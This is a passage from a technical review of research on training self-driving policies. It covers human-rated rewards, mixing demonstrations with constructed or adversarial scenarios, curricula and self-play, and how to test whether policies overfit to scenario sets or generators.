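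Each path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. They can deduct more when several faults occur together. On the basic scale, a path loses 2 points for either a light collision or a fatal one, and a safe path with unnecessary braking and some hesitation loses the same. The scale therefore works better for finding an acceptable path than for ranking bad ones.

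The raters can also move through the whole recording and check each path against the later movements of other road users. This helps them spot a collision, but it can also make a reckless decision look good. If the lorry happened to slow down in the recording, a swerve that had a 50% chance of causing a crash will appear safe.

A new policy's score depends on how closely its path matches one of the three rated paths. At motorway speed, it receives a rated path's full score if it is within 4 metres of that path lengthwise and 1 metre sideways after three seconds. The score falls quickly outside this area, but never below 4. A second check after five seconds allows larger differences.

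These margins allow for many good ways to drive, but they are wide for a near-crash. In the cut-in example, one extra metre was enough to avoid the collision, so a path that hits the other car could get the same score as one that just misses it. A response unlike any of the three rated paths gets a score of 4, whether it is dangerous or only unusual.

*Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the paths actually driven in the validation scenes scored 8.13 on this measure and its driving model scored 8.12. The recordings mix manual and automated driving, so 8.13 is not a human score. The similar scores also don't mean that the model drives as safely as the recorded vehicles did, because its actions never affect what happens next in the test.

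Rowe and colleagues then used the ratings of fewer than 500 scenes as a reward for further training, which raised the score on the official test from 7.91 to 7.99. The gain is small, but it shows that developers can use human judgements for training as well as testing. Xu and colleagues found only a mild correlation between a model's rating and how closely the model matched the recorded path, so copying the recorded driver and satisfying the raters are partly different goals.

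### Reaction or judgement

A person driving through a simulated cut-in has about two seconds to respond, while a person comparing two videos can replay them and think. The second person's judgement is usually a better guide to what the car should do, because the car doesn't share the driver's delays. In the earlier set of 100 cut-ins, 31 were avoidable only by braking sooner than a competent human driver could, so a policy that copied human reactions perfectly would crash in all 31.

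Split-second reactions are more useful for simulating the other drivers. If another car's driver would freeze or swerve, the simulation should include that, even if nobody would recommend it. Reactions also show what a competent person can be expected to manage, and the UN regulation uses its model driver for this purpose. Some skills, such as controlling a skid, may be easier for an expert to demonstrate than for a rater to recognise.

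Considered judgements have their own weaknesses. Raters don't feel the braking or face the consequences, and passengers may care less about the people in the lorry than the lorry's driver would. Combining the answers of people who disagree can also produce a reward that matches nobody's preferences. If half of the raters always choose the light collision and the other half always choose the swerve, the logistic model will give both the same reward.

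## Does training on constructed scenarios reduce crashes, and in what mix with demonstrations?

In simulation, policies trained partly on constructed scenarios have crashed less than policies trained only on recordings, but the reduction ranges from 2% to more than 60%. None of the studies below tested its policies on public roads. They also measure ordinary driving in different ways, which matters because a car can avoid many collisions by driving too slowly to get anywhere.

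### Imitation plus a reward

Waymo researchers first tried a related idea with difficult recordings instead of constructed scenarios. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 6.4 million ten-second recordings for training. Their method, BC-SAC, combines behaviour cloning with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error. The policy maximises

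expected reward + *λ* × average log-probability of the recorded actions.

The policy earns the reward while it drives in simulation. The second term is the behaviour-cloning objective, calculated on the recordings, and *λ* sets its weight.

The balance between the two terms depends on how common a state is in the recordings relative to the policy's own driving. Suppose braking in a given state earns one point more than carrying on, but only 20% of the recorded drivers braked, and *λ* is 1. If the state is equally common in both, the objective is highest when the policy brakes 45% of the time. If the state is ten times as common in the recordings, the best rate is 22%, close to what the drivers did. If it is a tenth as common in the recordings, the best rate is 92%, mostly because of the reward.

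The reward can be simple because the policy learns its driving style from imitation. The policy loses points when its vehicle comes within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road. The penalty depends only on distance, so it is the same for a light collision and a fatal one.

To find difficult scenes, Lu and colleagues trained a network to predict when an existing Waymo planner would crash or nearly crash. They then trained policies on all the recordings, on the hardest 10% (400,000 recordings) or on the hardest 1% (40,000). The table gives the share of ten-second test scenes in which the policy hit something or left the road. Route progress is the distance the policy covered across all test scenes, relative to the recorded car's. MGAIL is the closed-loop imitation method described earlier.

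| Training recordings | Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenes | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Behaviour cloning | 9.74% | 4.35% | 99.0% |
| All | MGAIL | 7.28% | 2.48% | 99.6% |
| All | BC-SAC | 3.72% | 3.35% | 95.3% |
| Hardest 10% | Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| Hardest 10% | MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Hardest 10% | BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |
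| Hardest 1% | Behaviour cloning | 7.66% | 6.85% | 94.1% |
| Hardest 1% | MGAIL | 4.24% | 3.79% | 93.1% |
| Hardest 1% | BC-SAC | 3.61% | 3.38% | 75.0% |

In the paper's headline result, BC-SAC failed over 38% less often than MGAIL on the hardest scenes after both had trained on the hardest 10%. It failed 55% less often than behaviour cloning. Across all scenes, BC-SAC failed slightly more often than MGAIL and covered less distance. In a separate test, a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance without making the policy much less safe.

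Behaviour cloning trained on the hardest 1% did better on the hardest scenes than behaviour cloning trained on everything, but worse on every easier test set. Behaviour cloning learns all of its driving from recordings, including how to stay on an ordinary road, and this policy had 40,000 of them instead of 6.4 million. Lu and colleagues attributed the result to the amount of data. Covariate shift may also have contributed, since the policy trained on hard scenes and then drove in ordinary ones. Testing a policy trained on 40,000 randomly chosen recordings would have separated the two explanations.

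BC-SAC's failure rates were almost the same whether it trained on all the data or only the hardest 1%. Its reward includes a road-edge penalty wherever the policy drives, so the policy can learn to avoid the edge without a recording of that road. Progress, which the reward did not include, fell from 95% with all the data to 75% with the hardest 1%, though it varied a lot between training runs.

Some of BC-SAC's failures may also come from the simulator, where other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not react. In a sample of 40 BC-SAC failures, 15 occurred because the car had left its recorded path and a replayed vehicle then drove into it. The same happened in 6 of 40 MGAIL failures.

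### Scripted emergencies among ordinary recordings

The only difficult scenes BC-SAC can train on are ones that have already happened. In *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop*, Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2023) added scripted ones. They trained a policy to control the simulated vehicles around an automated car on a motorway, using 465 ordinary recordings of 20 seconds each and 167 constructed scenarios. The constructed scenarios were specific versions of 25 general types, such as cut-ins, merges and hard braking. In each one, a scripted vehicle makes the dangerous move and the policy controls all the others.

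Nobody had demonstrated a response to the scripted scenarios, so the imitation objective applied only to the ordinary recordings. The policy lost a point for colliding or leaving the road in both kinds of scene. Zhang and colleagues also tried "mined" scenes, the ordinary recordings in which a policy trained by imitation alone had crashed or left the road. The position error in the table is the distance between a simulated vehicle and its recorded counterpart after five seconds.

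| Training scenes | Collisions, ordinary traffic | Position error, ordinary traffic | Collisions, constructed scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.38% | 5.05 m | 9.60% |
| Mined | 0.45% | 5.34 m | 9.42% |
| Ordinary and mined | 0.38% | 5.27 m | 9.04% |
| Constructed | 0.58% | 6.26 m | 4.00% |
| Ordinary and constructed | 0.38% | 5.16 m | 3.61% |

Adding constructed scenarios cut collisions in such scenarios by 62% and left ordinary driving almost unchanged. Mined scenes hardly helped, although selecting hard recordings had helped every method at Waymo. The difference is probably due to dataset size, since Waymo's researchers could choose 400,000 difficult recordings from millions, while a set of 465 contains few difficult scenes. The test favoured the constructed scenarios because it used the same 25 logical scenarios with different parameter values. Even in unfamiliar types of scenario,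 though, the mixed policy crashed less than half as often as pure imitation.

When Zhang and colleagues then raised the share of constructed scenarios from 30% to 70%, collisions in those scenarios fell from 4.1% to 3.5% and collisions in ordinary traffic rose from 0.35% to 0.56%. Both changes are within the measurement error. The position error worsened more clearly, from 5.2 to 6.1 metres.

Imitation was essential to the result. A policy trained with the reward alone had the lowest collision rate in ordinary traffic, 0.23%, but it had learned to avoid collisions by slowing down. After five seconds, its vehicles were on average 57 metres from their recorded positions.

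These figures may not apply to a single automated car. One model controls every vehicle except the scripted one and receives all of their positions, so a neighbouring vehicle can make room for one that has to swerve. A real car can't rely on the lorry beside it to do this.

### One set of scenarios, two planners

Theocharous and colleagues tested their photorealistic constructed scenarios on UniAD and SparseDrive, two neural networks that plan a path from camera images. Both had already been trained on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded driving. The researchers trained them further on 100 ordinary scenes (about 4,000 frames) and 100 constructed ones (about 3,800 frames). In the constructed scenes, another vehicle crossed the car's path or approached head-on. The researchers updated only the parts of the networks that predict motion and plan, not the parts that process images.

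The main test was NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop benchmark that also puts planners on a collision course in rebuilt nuScenes scenes but uses different rendering software. Each version of each planner drove 2,000 runs.

| Planner | All runs | Head-on | Stationary obstacle | From the side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD before | 66.7% | 90.2% | 33.1% | 76.8% |
| UniAD after | 65.2% | 94.0% | 23.1% | 78.4% |
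| SparseDrive before | 52.7% | 69.0% | 56.3% | 32.8% |
| SparseDrive after | 28.2% | 50.6% | 19.7% | 14.4% |

SparseDrive's collision rate fell by almost half, while UniAD's barely changed overall and rose slightly in two of the three kinds of conflict. Theocharous and colleagues hypothesise that the difference may come from how the planners represent a path. SparseDrive starts from a fixed list of 18 typical manoeuvres, to which the researchers added nine taken from the constructed evasions. UniAD has no such list and had to learn the new behaviour by adjusting its existing network. Adding the nine manoeuvres without further training raised SparseDrive's collision rate to 57.0%.

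Anyone choosing between the planners on open-loop tests would have chosen the wrong one. On 20 constructed scenarios held out of training, UniAD's average distance from the calculated avoidance path after three seconds fell from 16.8 metres to 2.0, while SparseDrive's rose from 2.0 to 2.4.

The training that improved SparseDrive may also have made it somewhat worse at ordinary driving. On ordinary nuScenes recordings, its error after three seconds rose from 0.95 to 1.62 metres, and the share of its planned paths that would hit something rose from 0.23% to 0.34%. UniAD's results hardly changed. These figures are also open-loop, so they may overstate or understate the harm. The study did not include a closed-loop test of ordinary driving.

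The 28.2% is harder to interpret for two reasons. SparseDrive's closed-loop performance peaked after the second of five passes through the training data and then declined, and the researchers report the version from the peak. If they used NeuroNCAP to find that peak, the result looks somewhat better than it should. They also did not train a version further on the 100 ordinary scenes alone, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the constructed ones, though ordinary scenes seem unlikely to teach a planner to swerve around an oncoming car.

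### Turning ordinary traffic against the car

Other researchers alter recorded traffic while the policy trains. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, used 480 nine-second scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, 382 for training and 98 for testing. Their policies were trained by reinforcement learning, not imitation, so the recordings supplied only the roads and the other traffic. The baseline policy trained among vehicles that replayed their recorded movements. The other policies sometimes met a vehicle that an algorithm had steered towards them. For one of these policies, the algorithm was CAT, the method described earlier that picks the most dangerous of several plausible paths.

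| Training | Crashes, ordinary scenes | Crashes, adversarial scenes | Route completed, ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay only | 18.65% | 40.31% | 73.7% |
| CAT | 15.95% | 35.77% | 75.7% |
| Avoidable attacks, random order | 14.79% | 33.27% | 77.8% |
| Avoidable attacks, chosen by difficulty | 11.80% | 31.37% | 79.3% |

The full method reduced crashes by 37% in ordinary scenes and by 22% in adversarial ones, compared with replay alone. CAT accounted for about half of the improvement in adversarial scenes. Choosing scenarios by difficulty produced the largest gain in ordinary scenes. Results varied by about two percentage points between training runs, so the smaller gains are uncertain.

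Ordinary driving improved here, while SparseDrive's probably got worse, but the starting points were very different. Even the best policy here crashed in 11.8% of nine-second scenes, a rate of about once a minute, so it had not mastered ordinary driving. With only 382 scenes to learn from, it may have benefited from any variation in the traffic, dangerous or not.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) gives some evidence that the danger itself helps. Its method, ADV-0, treats training as a contest in which an attacker tries to lower the policy's total reward. The attacker proposes several paths for another vehicle and estimates the policy's return *J* against each. It then picks a path with a probability proportional to

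exp(−*J*/*τ*).

The attacker also keeps learning, so it can find new weaknesses after the policy has fixed the old ones. The temperature, *τ*, controls how aggressive the attacks are. Near zero, the attacker always picks the most harmful path. At 5, it picks almost at random, which produces varied traffic with little extra danger. Policies did best at 0.1, so favoring harmful paths worked better than picking almost at random or always picking the most harmful one.

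The researchers averaged their main results over six reinforcement learning algorithms, with five training runs each. On ordinary recordings, ADV-0 policies crashed in 15.9% of scenes, compared with 18.3% for CAT and 20.9% for replay alone. Across five test environments, four of them adversarial, the average crash rates were 24.0% for ADV-0, 27.9% for CAT and 32.0% for replay alone. ADV-0 policies also completed more of their routes than those trained on replay alone.

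Another test used real recordings selected for very small safety margins, hard braking or unusual movements. When the surrounding traffic could react, policies trained on replay had a near-miss in 90% of these scenes, compared with 63% for ADV-0 policies. This is better evidence of useful skill than a test against generated attacks, because no attacker designed the scenes.

ADV-0 also helped two planners that had first learned from recordings. PlanTF's crash rate fell from 35.7% to 26.3% and SMART's from 39.6% to 30.5%. Both remained worse than the policies trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that planners trained by behaviour cloning recover badly from unfamiliar states, and that they react more slowly because they plan a whole path before a controller carries it out.

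The paper adds a theorem about real roads. It says that the policy's return in real traffic is at least its return against the attacker minus

(√2 *γV*/(1 − *γ*)) × √*D*.

Here *V* is the highest possible return, *γ* is the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and *D* measures how far the attacker's traffic departs from ordinary traffic. With a typical *γ* of 0.99, the amount subtracted is about 140*V*√*D*. The theorem then guarantees a return above zero only if *D* is below about 0.00005. An attacker that always takes the worse of two equally likely paths has a *D* of 0.69. The theorem also assumes that real traffic stays close to the model of ordinary traffic. The evidence for ADV-0 therefore comes from its experiments.

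Those experiments share some researchers, a simulator and a source of recordings with the ones by Mei and colleagues, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

*Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (Kim and Choi, 2026) comes from a different group but also uses the Waymo data. Its method, COSTER, adds a vehicle already touching the automated car and works backwards to find how it got there. Kim and Choi report that training on the resulting scenarios reduced collisions by 31% in safety-critical Waymo scenes, and that the trained policies completed their driving task more often.

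### Why impossible scenarios teach little

A relentless attacker tends to produce crashes that nobody could avoid, and a policy learns little from these because all its options end the same way. Suppose the policy brakes with probability *q*, and its return is *B* if it brakes and *C* if it carries on. Its expected return is *qB* + (1 − *q*)*C*, which changes with *q* at the rate *B* − *C*. If the car crashes either way, with a return of −10, *B* and *C* are equal and the rate is zero. Such scenarios still add random variation to the gradient estimate, as Liu and Feng argue uneventful recordings do.

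Training on unavoidable crashes could also make the policy overcautious. If nothing helps once the cut-in has begun, the policy can improve its score only by changing how it drives beforehand, for instance by driving very slowly and staying far from all other traffic. Mei and colleagues warn of this, but their own results don't clearly show it, since the CAT policy completed slightly more of its route than the replay policy.

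Retraining the generator that proposes paths for the other vehicle reduced the share of impossible scenarios from about 4% to 0.1%. An automated expert drove each proposed scenario, and the generator learned to prefer paths that the expert could survive. Even 4% may have been a serious problem, because CAT picks the most dangerous of 32 candidates and so probably chose impossible ones much more than 4% of the time.

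This test of whether a scenario is solvable errs in both directions. The expert knows how the other vehicles will move, so some scenarios count as avoidable even though no car with ordinary sensors could avoid the crash. But it only brakes or accelerates along its planned route, so it may fail scenarios that a car could solve by swerving around an obstacle. It must also complete 85% of the route, so a scenario in which the right response is to stop and stay stopped may count as impossible.

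### How a curriculum chooses difficulty

Even scenarios in which a crash is avoidable waste training time if the policy has already mastered them. A *curriculum* is a rule for choosing which scenarios the policy practises at each stage of training. Mei and colleagues train a network to predict *p*, the chance that the current policy will get through a given scenario. Its inputs are the policy's actions in 149 standard states and in states from an earlier run of the same scenario. The curriculum picks each scenario with a probability proportional to 1 − *p*, so the policy practises most often the scenarios it is most likely to fail.

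This rule needs the check for impossible scenarios. In the earlier set of 100 cut-ins where the other car does not brake, a policy that responds exactly like the model driver in the UN regulation fails in 47 cases, and in 16 of those no braking can prevent a collision. Without a check, the policy would spend 34% of its practice on these 16 cases, and the share would grow as it mastered the others. With a check based on braking, it would spend all its practice on the 31 cases where faster braking helps.

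A developer could instead weight scenarios by *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when the policy succeeds half the time. Impossible scenarios then drop out without a separate check, because *p* is zero. However, any scenario that the policy could learn but has never survived also drops out, for the same reason. In the example, all 100 cut-ins would get a weight of zero, and the policy would learn nothing until random variation in its braking produced a first success.

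Predicting difficulty seems to matter more than having a curriculum. Mei and colleagues also tried a fixed ranking of difficulty and a rule based on the policy's past results, using the same avoidable attacks. Crash rates in ordinary scenes were 14.70% and 14.85%, about the same as the 14.79% for random order. Using a prediction of the policy's current ability lowered the rate to 11.80%. That method also reached a crash rate below 16% after about 564,000 training steps, compared with 950,000 for CAT.

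The network's predictions were right only 73% of the time overall, but 88.5% of the time when it was most confident that the policy would fail. The curriculum uses those scenarios most.

### Self-play

In *self-play*, copies of the policy control the other road users, so training needs neither demonstrations nor constructed scenarios. At first the copies drive badly and collide constantly. As the policy improves, so does the traffic around it, and the difficulty adjusts without a separate curriculum. Cut-ins occur without scripting, for example when another copy changes lanes to reach its exit.

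In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy without any human driving data. It drove 1.6 billion kilometres in simulation, about 10,000 times the distance in the Waymo recordings used for BC-SAC. It still achieved the best results up to then on three driving benchmarks, including tests among recorded human traffic. In simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

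Large-scale simulation makes rare events much easier to reach. Their simulator produces 42 years of driving experience per hour on one machine with eight graphics processors, or about 130 million ten-second stretches. An event that occurs in one of every hundred million stretches would appear more than once an hour on average. The archive of 6.4 million recordings would probably contain no example.

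But self-play helps only with events that self-play traffic produces. Copies of a skilled policy rarely misjudge a gap, look at a phone or fall asleep, and they may settle on conventions that human drivers don't share. The good results of self-play policies among recorded human traffic suggest that these differences matter less in everyday driving than one might expect. Those results are weaker evidence about emergencies, which are as rare in those recordings as in any others.

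The long average between incidents can't settle the question either. An event that occurs in one of every hundred million ten-second stretches happens about once in 32 years of continuous driving, so a policy that crashed every time could still average 17.5 years between incidents.

Self-play also depends on a reward that someone has to write, and it is difficult to rank a light collision against a dangerous swerve. The policy learns from the positions and speeds of other road users, which the simulator supplies directly. A policy that drives from camera images would need rendered scenes, and rendering 1.6 billion kilometres of them would take far more computation. Self-play may therefore be most useful for learning how to interact with traffic once another system has detected it.

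### What mix do the studies support?

The studies that combine demonstrations with constructed scenarios support keeping plenty of ordinary driving in the training data. Zhang and colleagues found that training on constructed scenarios alone produced less humanlike driving than training on the mixture, and no fewer collisions. SparseDrive got worse after two passes through its data, even though about half of the frames were ordinary. At Waymo, behaviour cloning did best when trained on the hardest 10% of recordings, but lost much of its skill at ordinary driving when trained on the hardest 1%.

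Demonstrations teach the policy how people normally drive, but they include few emergencies, so a reward or a calculated response has to teach it what to do in those. Policies trained with a safety reward and no imitation were fairly safe in difficult scenes but drove too slowly, both at Waymo and in the motorway study.

There is much less evidence for an exact ratio. Only Zhang and colleagues varied it systematically, and collision rates hardly changed as the share of constructed scenarios went from 30% to 70%. Half is a reasonable starting point, mainly because researchers have tried it. Mei and colleagues raise the chance of altering a scene to 90% by halfway through training. This may not conflict with an even split, because each altered scene is still an ordinary recording with one vehicle on a new path, and the car still has a route to complete. A nine-second scenario may contain six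 seconds of ordinary driving, so percentages from different studies aren't directly comparable.

A high share of constructed scenarios can also change which action earns the most reward. Suppose a neighbouring car drifts slightly towards the lane line. Braking early loses one point and always prevents a collision, which would lose 50, so braking is the better choice if more than 2% of drifting cars go on to cut in. On real roads, perhaps 0.1% do. If half of the training scenes contain a cut-in that starts this way, a policy that learns from the reward will brake for every car that drifts.

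The developer can correct for this by including many cut-ins in training but giving each one a small weight. The policy then gets enough examples without learning that cut-ins are common. The right weight depends on how often drifting cars cut in, which the developer can learn only from recordings of real traffic.

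## Do agents learn the scenario set instead of the general skill?

A car that has practised a thousand simulated cut-ins may have learned to handle cut-ins in general, or only those thousand. Training on constructed scenarios usually lowers crash rates in simulation, but many test scenarios closely resemble the training ones. A policy that does well in training for reasons that don't apply elsewhere has *overfitted*. A policy can overfit in at least three ways, and each needs a different test.

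| Kind of overfitting | What the policy may have learned from simulated cut-ins | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| To the exact scenes | To brake near the bridge where every cut-in happened | The same type of scenario with new places, gaps and speeds |
| To the scenario types | To respond to cut-ins but not to a mattress falling off a lorry | Held-out scenarios, of a kind the policy never trained on |
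| To the generator | To wait for the sharp steering movement with which the software starts every cut-in | Scenarios from another generator, or real near-crashes |

A policy can pass one of these tests and fail another. The main test in the motorway study by Zhang, Tu and colleagues reused the scenario types from training, so it could detect only overfitting to exact scenes. Theocharous and colleagues tested on another group's scenarios, so SparseDrive's large improvement is evidence against overfitting to the generator, while UniAD's small gain is inconclusive.

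### One change at a time

When a test changes the road, the traffic and the type of danger at once, it is unclear which change caused a lower score. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) avoids this problem by using 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same road, starting positions and traffic. One contains a standard CARLA scenario or an ordinary drive, and the other adds a single change.

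The changes fall into 17 new classes of scenario. For example, an animal crosses the road instead of a pedestrian, the car ahead brakes hard without brake lights, or a parked car stands at an odd angle. Developers are not allowed to train on the benchmark's routes, scenario definitions or new objects.

Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned driving models, running each three times. The table shows how often the models completed a route successfully.

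| Model | Main input | Standard routes | Changed routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Object positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
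| Rule-based planner | Simulator data | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The learned models' average success rate fell from 63% to 48%, with an average relative fall of 22.8% per model. PlanT 2.0 had the best result on the standard routes and the largest fall. Its lead over HiP-AD shrank from 14 percentage points to about one, which suggests that much of the lead came from familiarity with CARLA's standard scenarios.

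The rule-based planner's performance barely fell, but Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to cover the new scenarios. Its result therefore shows that the changed routes are solvable, but not that hand-written rules generalise better. The original planner, without the new rules, would have been a fairer comparison.

Some changes were much harder than others. Gerstenecker and colleagues compared their effects on the four strongest models using a combined score, the harmonic mean of the success rate and CARLA's driving score, which also accounts for infractions. Objects that the car should have ignored, such as a construction site in the opposite lane, lowered the combined score by only about 4%. Unfamiliar reasons to slow down lowered it by 7.2%, unfamiliar obstacles that the car had to steer around by 33.6%, and situations that required new behaviour by 53.6%.

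The small loss for braking is encouraging for the motorway example, since braking is also the usual response to a cut-in. However, none of the 17 classes is a motorway cut-in, and all the results come from a simulator whose images are only roughly realistic.

### The blocked road

In one of the scenarios that require new behaviour, lorries, vans or hay bales block the entire road. The car only has to stop and wait 60 seconds for the simulator to remove the obstacle. In the models' training scenarios, there had always been a way past. PlanT 2.0's combined score fell by 69.5%, even though the simulator gave it the positions of the objects. The score of TransFuser++, which uses sensors including lidar (laser distance measurement), fell by 26.7%. In one example, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle across the road but still planned to drive at full speed, so better detection would not have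 prevented the crash.

A harsher version puts a wall across the road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it. All four models' scores fell from nearly perfect to zero. The photograph can explain why a camera-based model drives on, but TransFuser++ also failed, and it uses lidar, which measures the distance to a wall regardless of what is printed on it.

These two comparisons probably exaggerate the effect of unfamiliarity. The matching standard route has no obstacle, so the fall includes the ordinary difficulty of dealing with one. The same is true of a route on which pedestrians walk along the car's lane, where SimLingo collided in 87% of cases.

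The construction-site pairs give a cleaner comparison, because both routes in each pair contain a construction site. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 on the standard version and zero after the researchers removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign. TransFuser++ scored 33 on the standard version and zero after they removed the sign. Each model seems to have learned to change lanes when it detected a particular object, whether or not something blocked the lane. Each scenario class has only about six pairs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

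A similar shortcut appeared when another vehicle caused the danger. In CARLA's standard scenarios, only emergency vehicles ignore the automated car's right of way. When an ordinary car did so instead, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 collided noticeably more often. They had learned to yield to emergency vehicles in particular, but vehicles that run red lights on real roads are usually not emergency vehicles.

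### What the models imitated

These failures can't be blamed on constructed scenarios alone, because the models also learned by imitation, and the experts they imitated were computer programs. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists the expert for five of the seven models. UniAD, Orion and HiP-AD imitated Think2Drive, a planner trained by reinforcement learning, while TransFuser++ and SimLingo imitated PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner. Of the other two, PlanT 2.0 also imitated PDM-Lite, and TCP learned from the Bench2Drive dataset, which an expert with access to simulator data recorded.

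The training data therefore has the weaknesses of both sources, because the models saw mostly competent driving in a small collection of scripted scenarios. *Fail2Drive* does not include a model trained on human driving alone, so it can't show whether human demonstrations would have produced a smaller fall. *LaWanle* (2026), a study of why driving models fail at simple turns, excludes CARLA benchmarks because their few scripted scenes let a policy overfit to the simulator.

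In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) had earlier traced some of their model's failures to their causes. The model receives a list of objects instead of images, so the researchers could move or remove one object and check how the planned path changed.

Some failures came from a lack of variety in the scenarios. In training, construction sites had always been in the same place relative to the car. When the researchers moved one to the opposite lane, the model still planned a path as if the site were in its own lane.

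Other failures came from the demonstrations. PDM-Lite pulls out to pass an obstacle only when the oncoming lane is free, and the training data contained only successful runs. The model therefore never saw a car that had begun to pull out and then had to give way. When the researchers turned the car by 10 to 15 degrees while traffic was approaching, its planned speed jumped to normal driving speed. The recordings also contained no examples of driving after a crash, and the model often kept accelerating after it hit something.

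The two problems combined in one scenario, in which a parked car pulls out in front of the automated car at a moment that depends on the automated car's speed. The model had learned to recognise the arrangement of parked cars and braked before any of them moved. The model's early braking delayed the other car's scripted move, so the automated car came closer to it than it ever had in training, a situation that the expert's recordings did not cover. At distances below about six metres, the model planned to drive at 36 km/h and caused a collision.

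Gerstenecker and colleagues recommend more varied obstacles, timings and expert manoeuvres, with larger safety margins. They did not test how much these changes would help.

### Does the policy memorise places?

PlanT 2.0 also did much worse in a town it hadn't trained in. On 20 long CARLA routes, its normalised driving score fell from 28.6 to 13.4 when the researchers left the test town out of the training data. This could be overfitting to exact scenes, but it could also be because the training data became less varied. The town had supplied almost 40% of the recordings, and the researchers replaced them by repeating recordings from other towns.

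Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, found no such effect for another planner, DrivoR. When they removed two test towns from its CARLA training data, about a fifth of the total, its success rate in those towns rose slightly, from 24.1% to 27.7%. On a benchmark made from real recordings, its score in Pittsburgh also rose after they removed all the Pittsburgh recordings from training. Memorised places are therefore unlikely to explain DrivoR's performance, though it drove much worse in CARLA than PlanT 2.0.

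### Passing a test without seeing the traffic

A related problem is that a policy can sometimes pass a test without the skill the test is supposed to measure. Löwens and colleagues studied this in their main experiment by replacing DrivoR's current camera input with stored information from up to ten earlier drives past nearly the same spot. These memories contain the road layout and some hints about where traffic is usually heavy, but nothing about the vehicles there now. The planner also received the car's current speed, acceleration and navigation command.

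On the first version of NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real recordings, the planner scored 93.7 with cameras and 91.1 with memories but no view of the traffic. With neither cameras nor memories, it scored 72.9.

Planners in NAVSIM only have to produce a four-second path. At the start, the car's own motion often shows that the recorded driver is already braking, and a planner without cameras can use its memory of a pedestrian crossing ahead to predict that the braking will continue. This planner also drove more cautiously than the camera-based version, especially in places that are usually busy. A high score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a policy responds to other vehicles, though the result does not show that planners with cameras ignore them.

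The missing camera mattered much more on Bench2Drive, where the car starts from a standstill and its actions determine what happens next. The success rate fell from 30.5% with cameras to 9.5% with memories. The planner still completed all five routes in which another vehicle cuts in from a motorway slip road, because it always slowed down before the merge. It never saw the other vehicle, but a developer who looked only at these routes might conclude that it had learned to handle cut-ins.

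One way to expose this habit is to run the same routes without a cut-in and count unnecessary braking as a fault. Another is to insert vehicles that were not in the original recordings. In 21 such safety tests in the RealEngine simulator, the planner scored 53.8 with cameras and 28.1 with memories. The two versions had been almost equal on ordinary recordings in the same simulator when their paths were scored without feedback.

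### Trained against one generator, tested against another

Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, tested directly for overfitting to a generator. They trained policies by reinforcement learning on 300 recorded Waymo scenes. One policy trained only among vehicles that replayed their recorded movements. The others also faced attacking vehicles produced by simple rules, CAT or a new generator called SAGE.

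SAGE starts with a network that predicts how vehicles move. The researchers train one copy to favour dangerous movements and another to favour realistic ones, then average the two copies' parameters in any proportion. Changing the proportion makes the attacks more or less aggressive without training a new generator. During policy training, the attacks become more aggressive, and their frequency rises from one drive in ten to nine in ten.

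The table gives the collision rate of each policy against each generator's attacks.

| Policy trained against | SAGE attacks | CAT attacks | Rule-based attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 31% | 30.7% | 33.4% |
| CAT | 37% | 29.8% | 38.9% |
| Rules | 33% | 34.8% | 29.3% |
| Replay only | 44% | 45.4% | 46.1% |

Against each generator's attacks, the policy trained with that generator collided least. But its collision rate was only about one to four percentage points below the next best policy's, and the results have error margins of two to five points.

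The share of the improvement over replay that carried over to other generators is a more informative measure. Training against CAT lowered the collision rate by about 16 percentage points on CAT's own attacks but by only 7 on each of the others, so less than half of the benefit transferred. Training against rule-based attacks lowered it by about 17 points on those attacks and 11 on the others. Training against SAGE lowered it by 13 points on SAGE's own attacks and 13 to 15 on the others, so there was no measurable loss.

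Nie and colleagues attribute SAGE's result to the wide range of attacks the policy met in training. The policy trained against rule-based attacks seems to have avoided some collisions by driving slowly. Against SAGE's attacks, it drove a third slower on average than the SAGE-trained policy and completed an average of 50% of the route, compared with 69%. All the generators altered Waymo scenes in the same simulator, so the cross-tests don't show how well any of these policies would handle other roads or real near-crashes.

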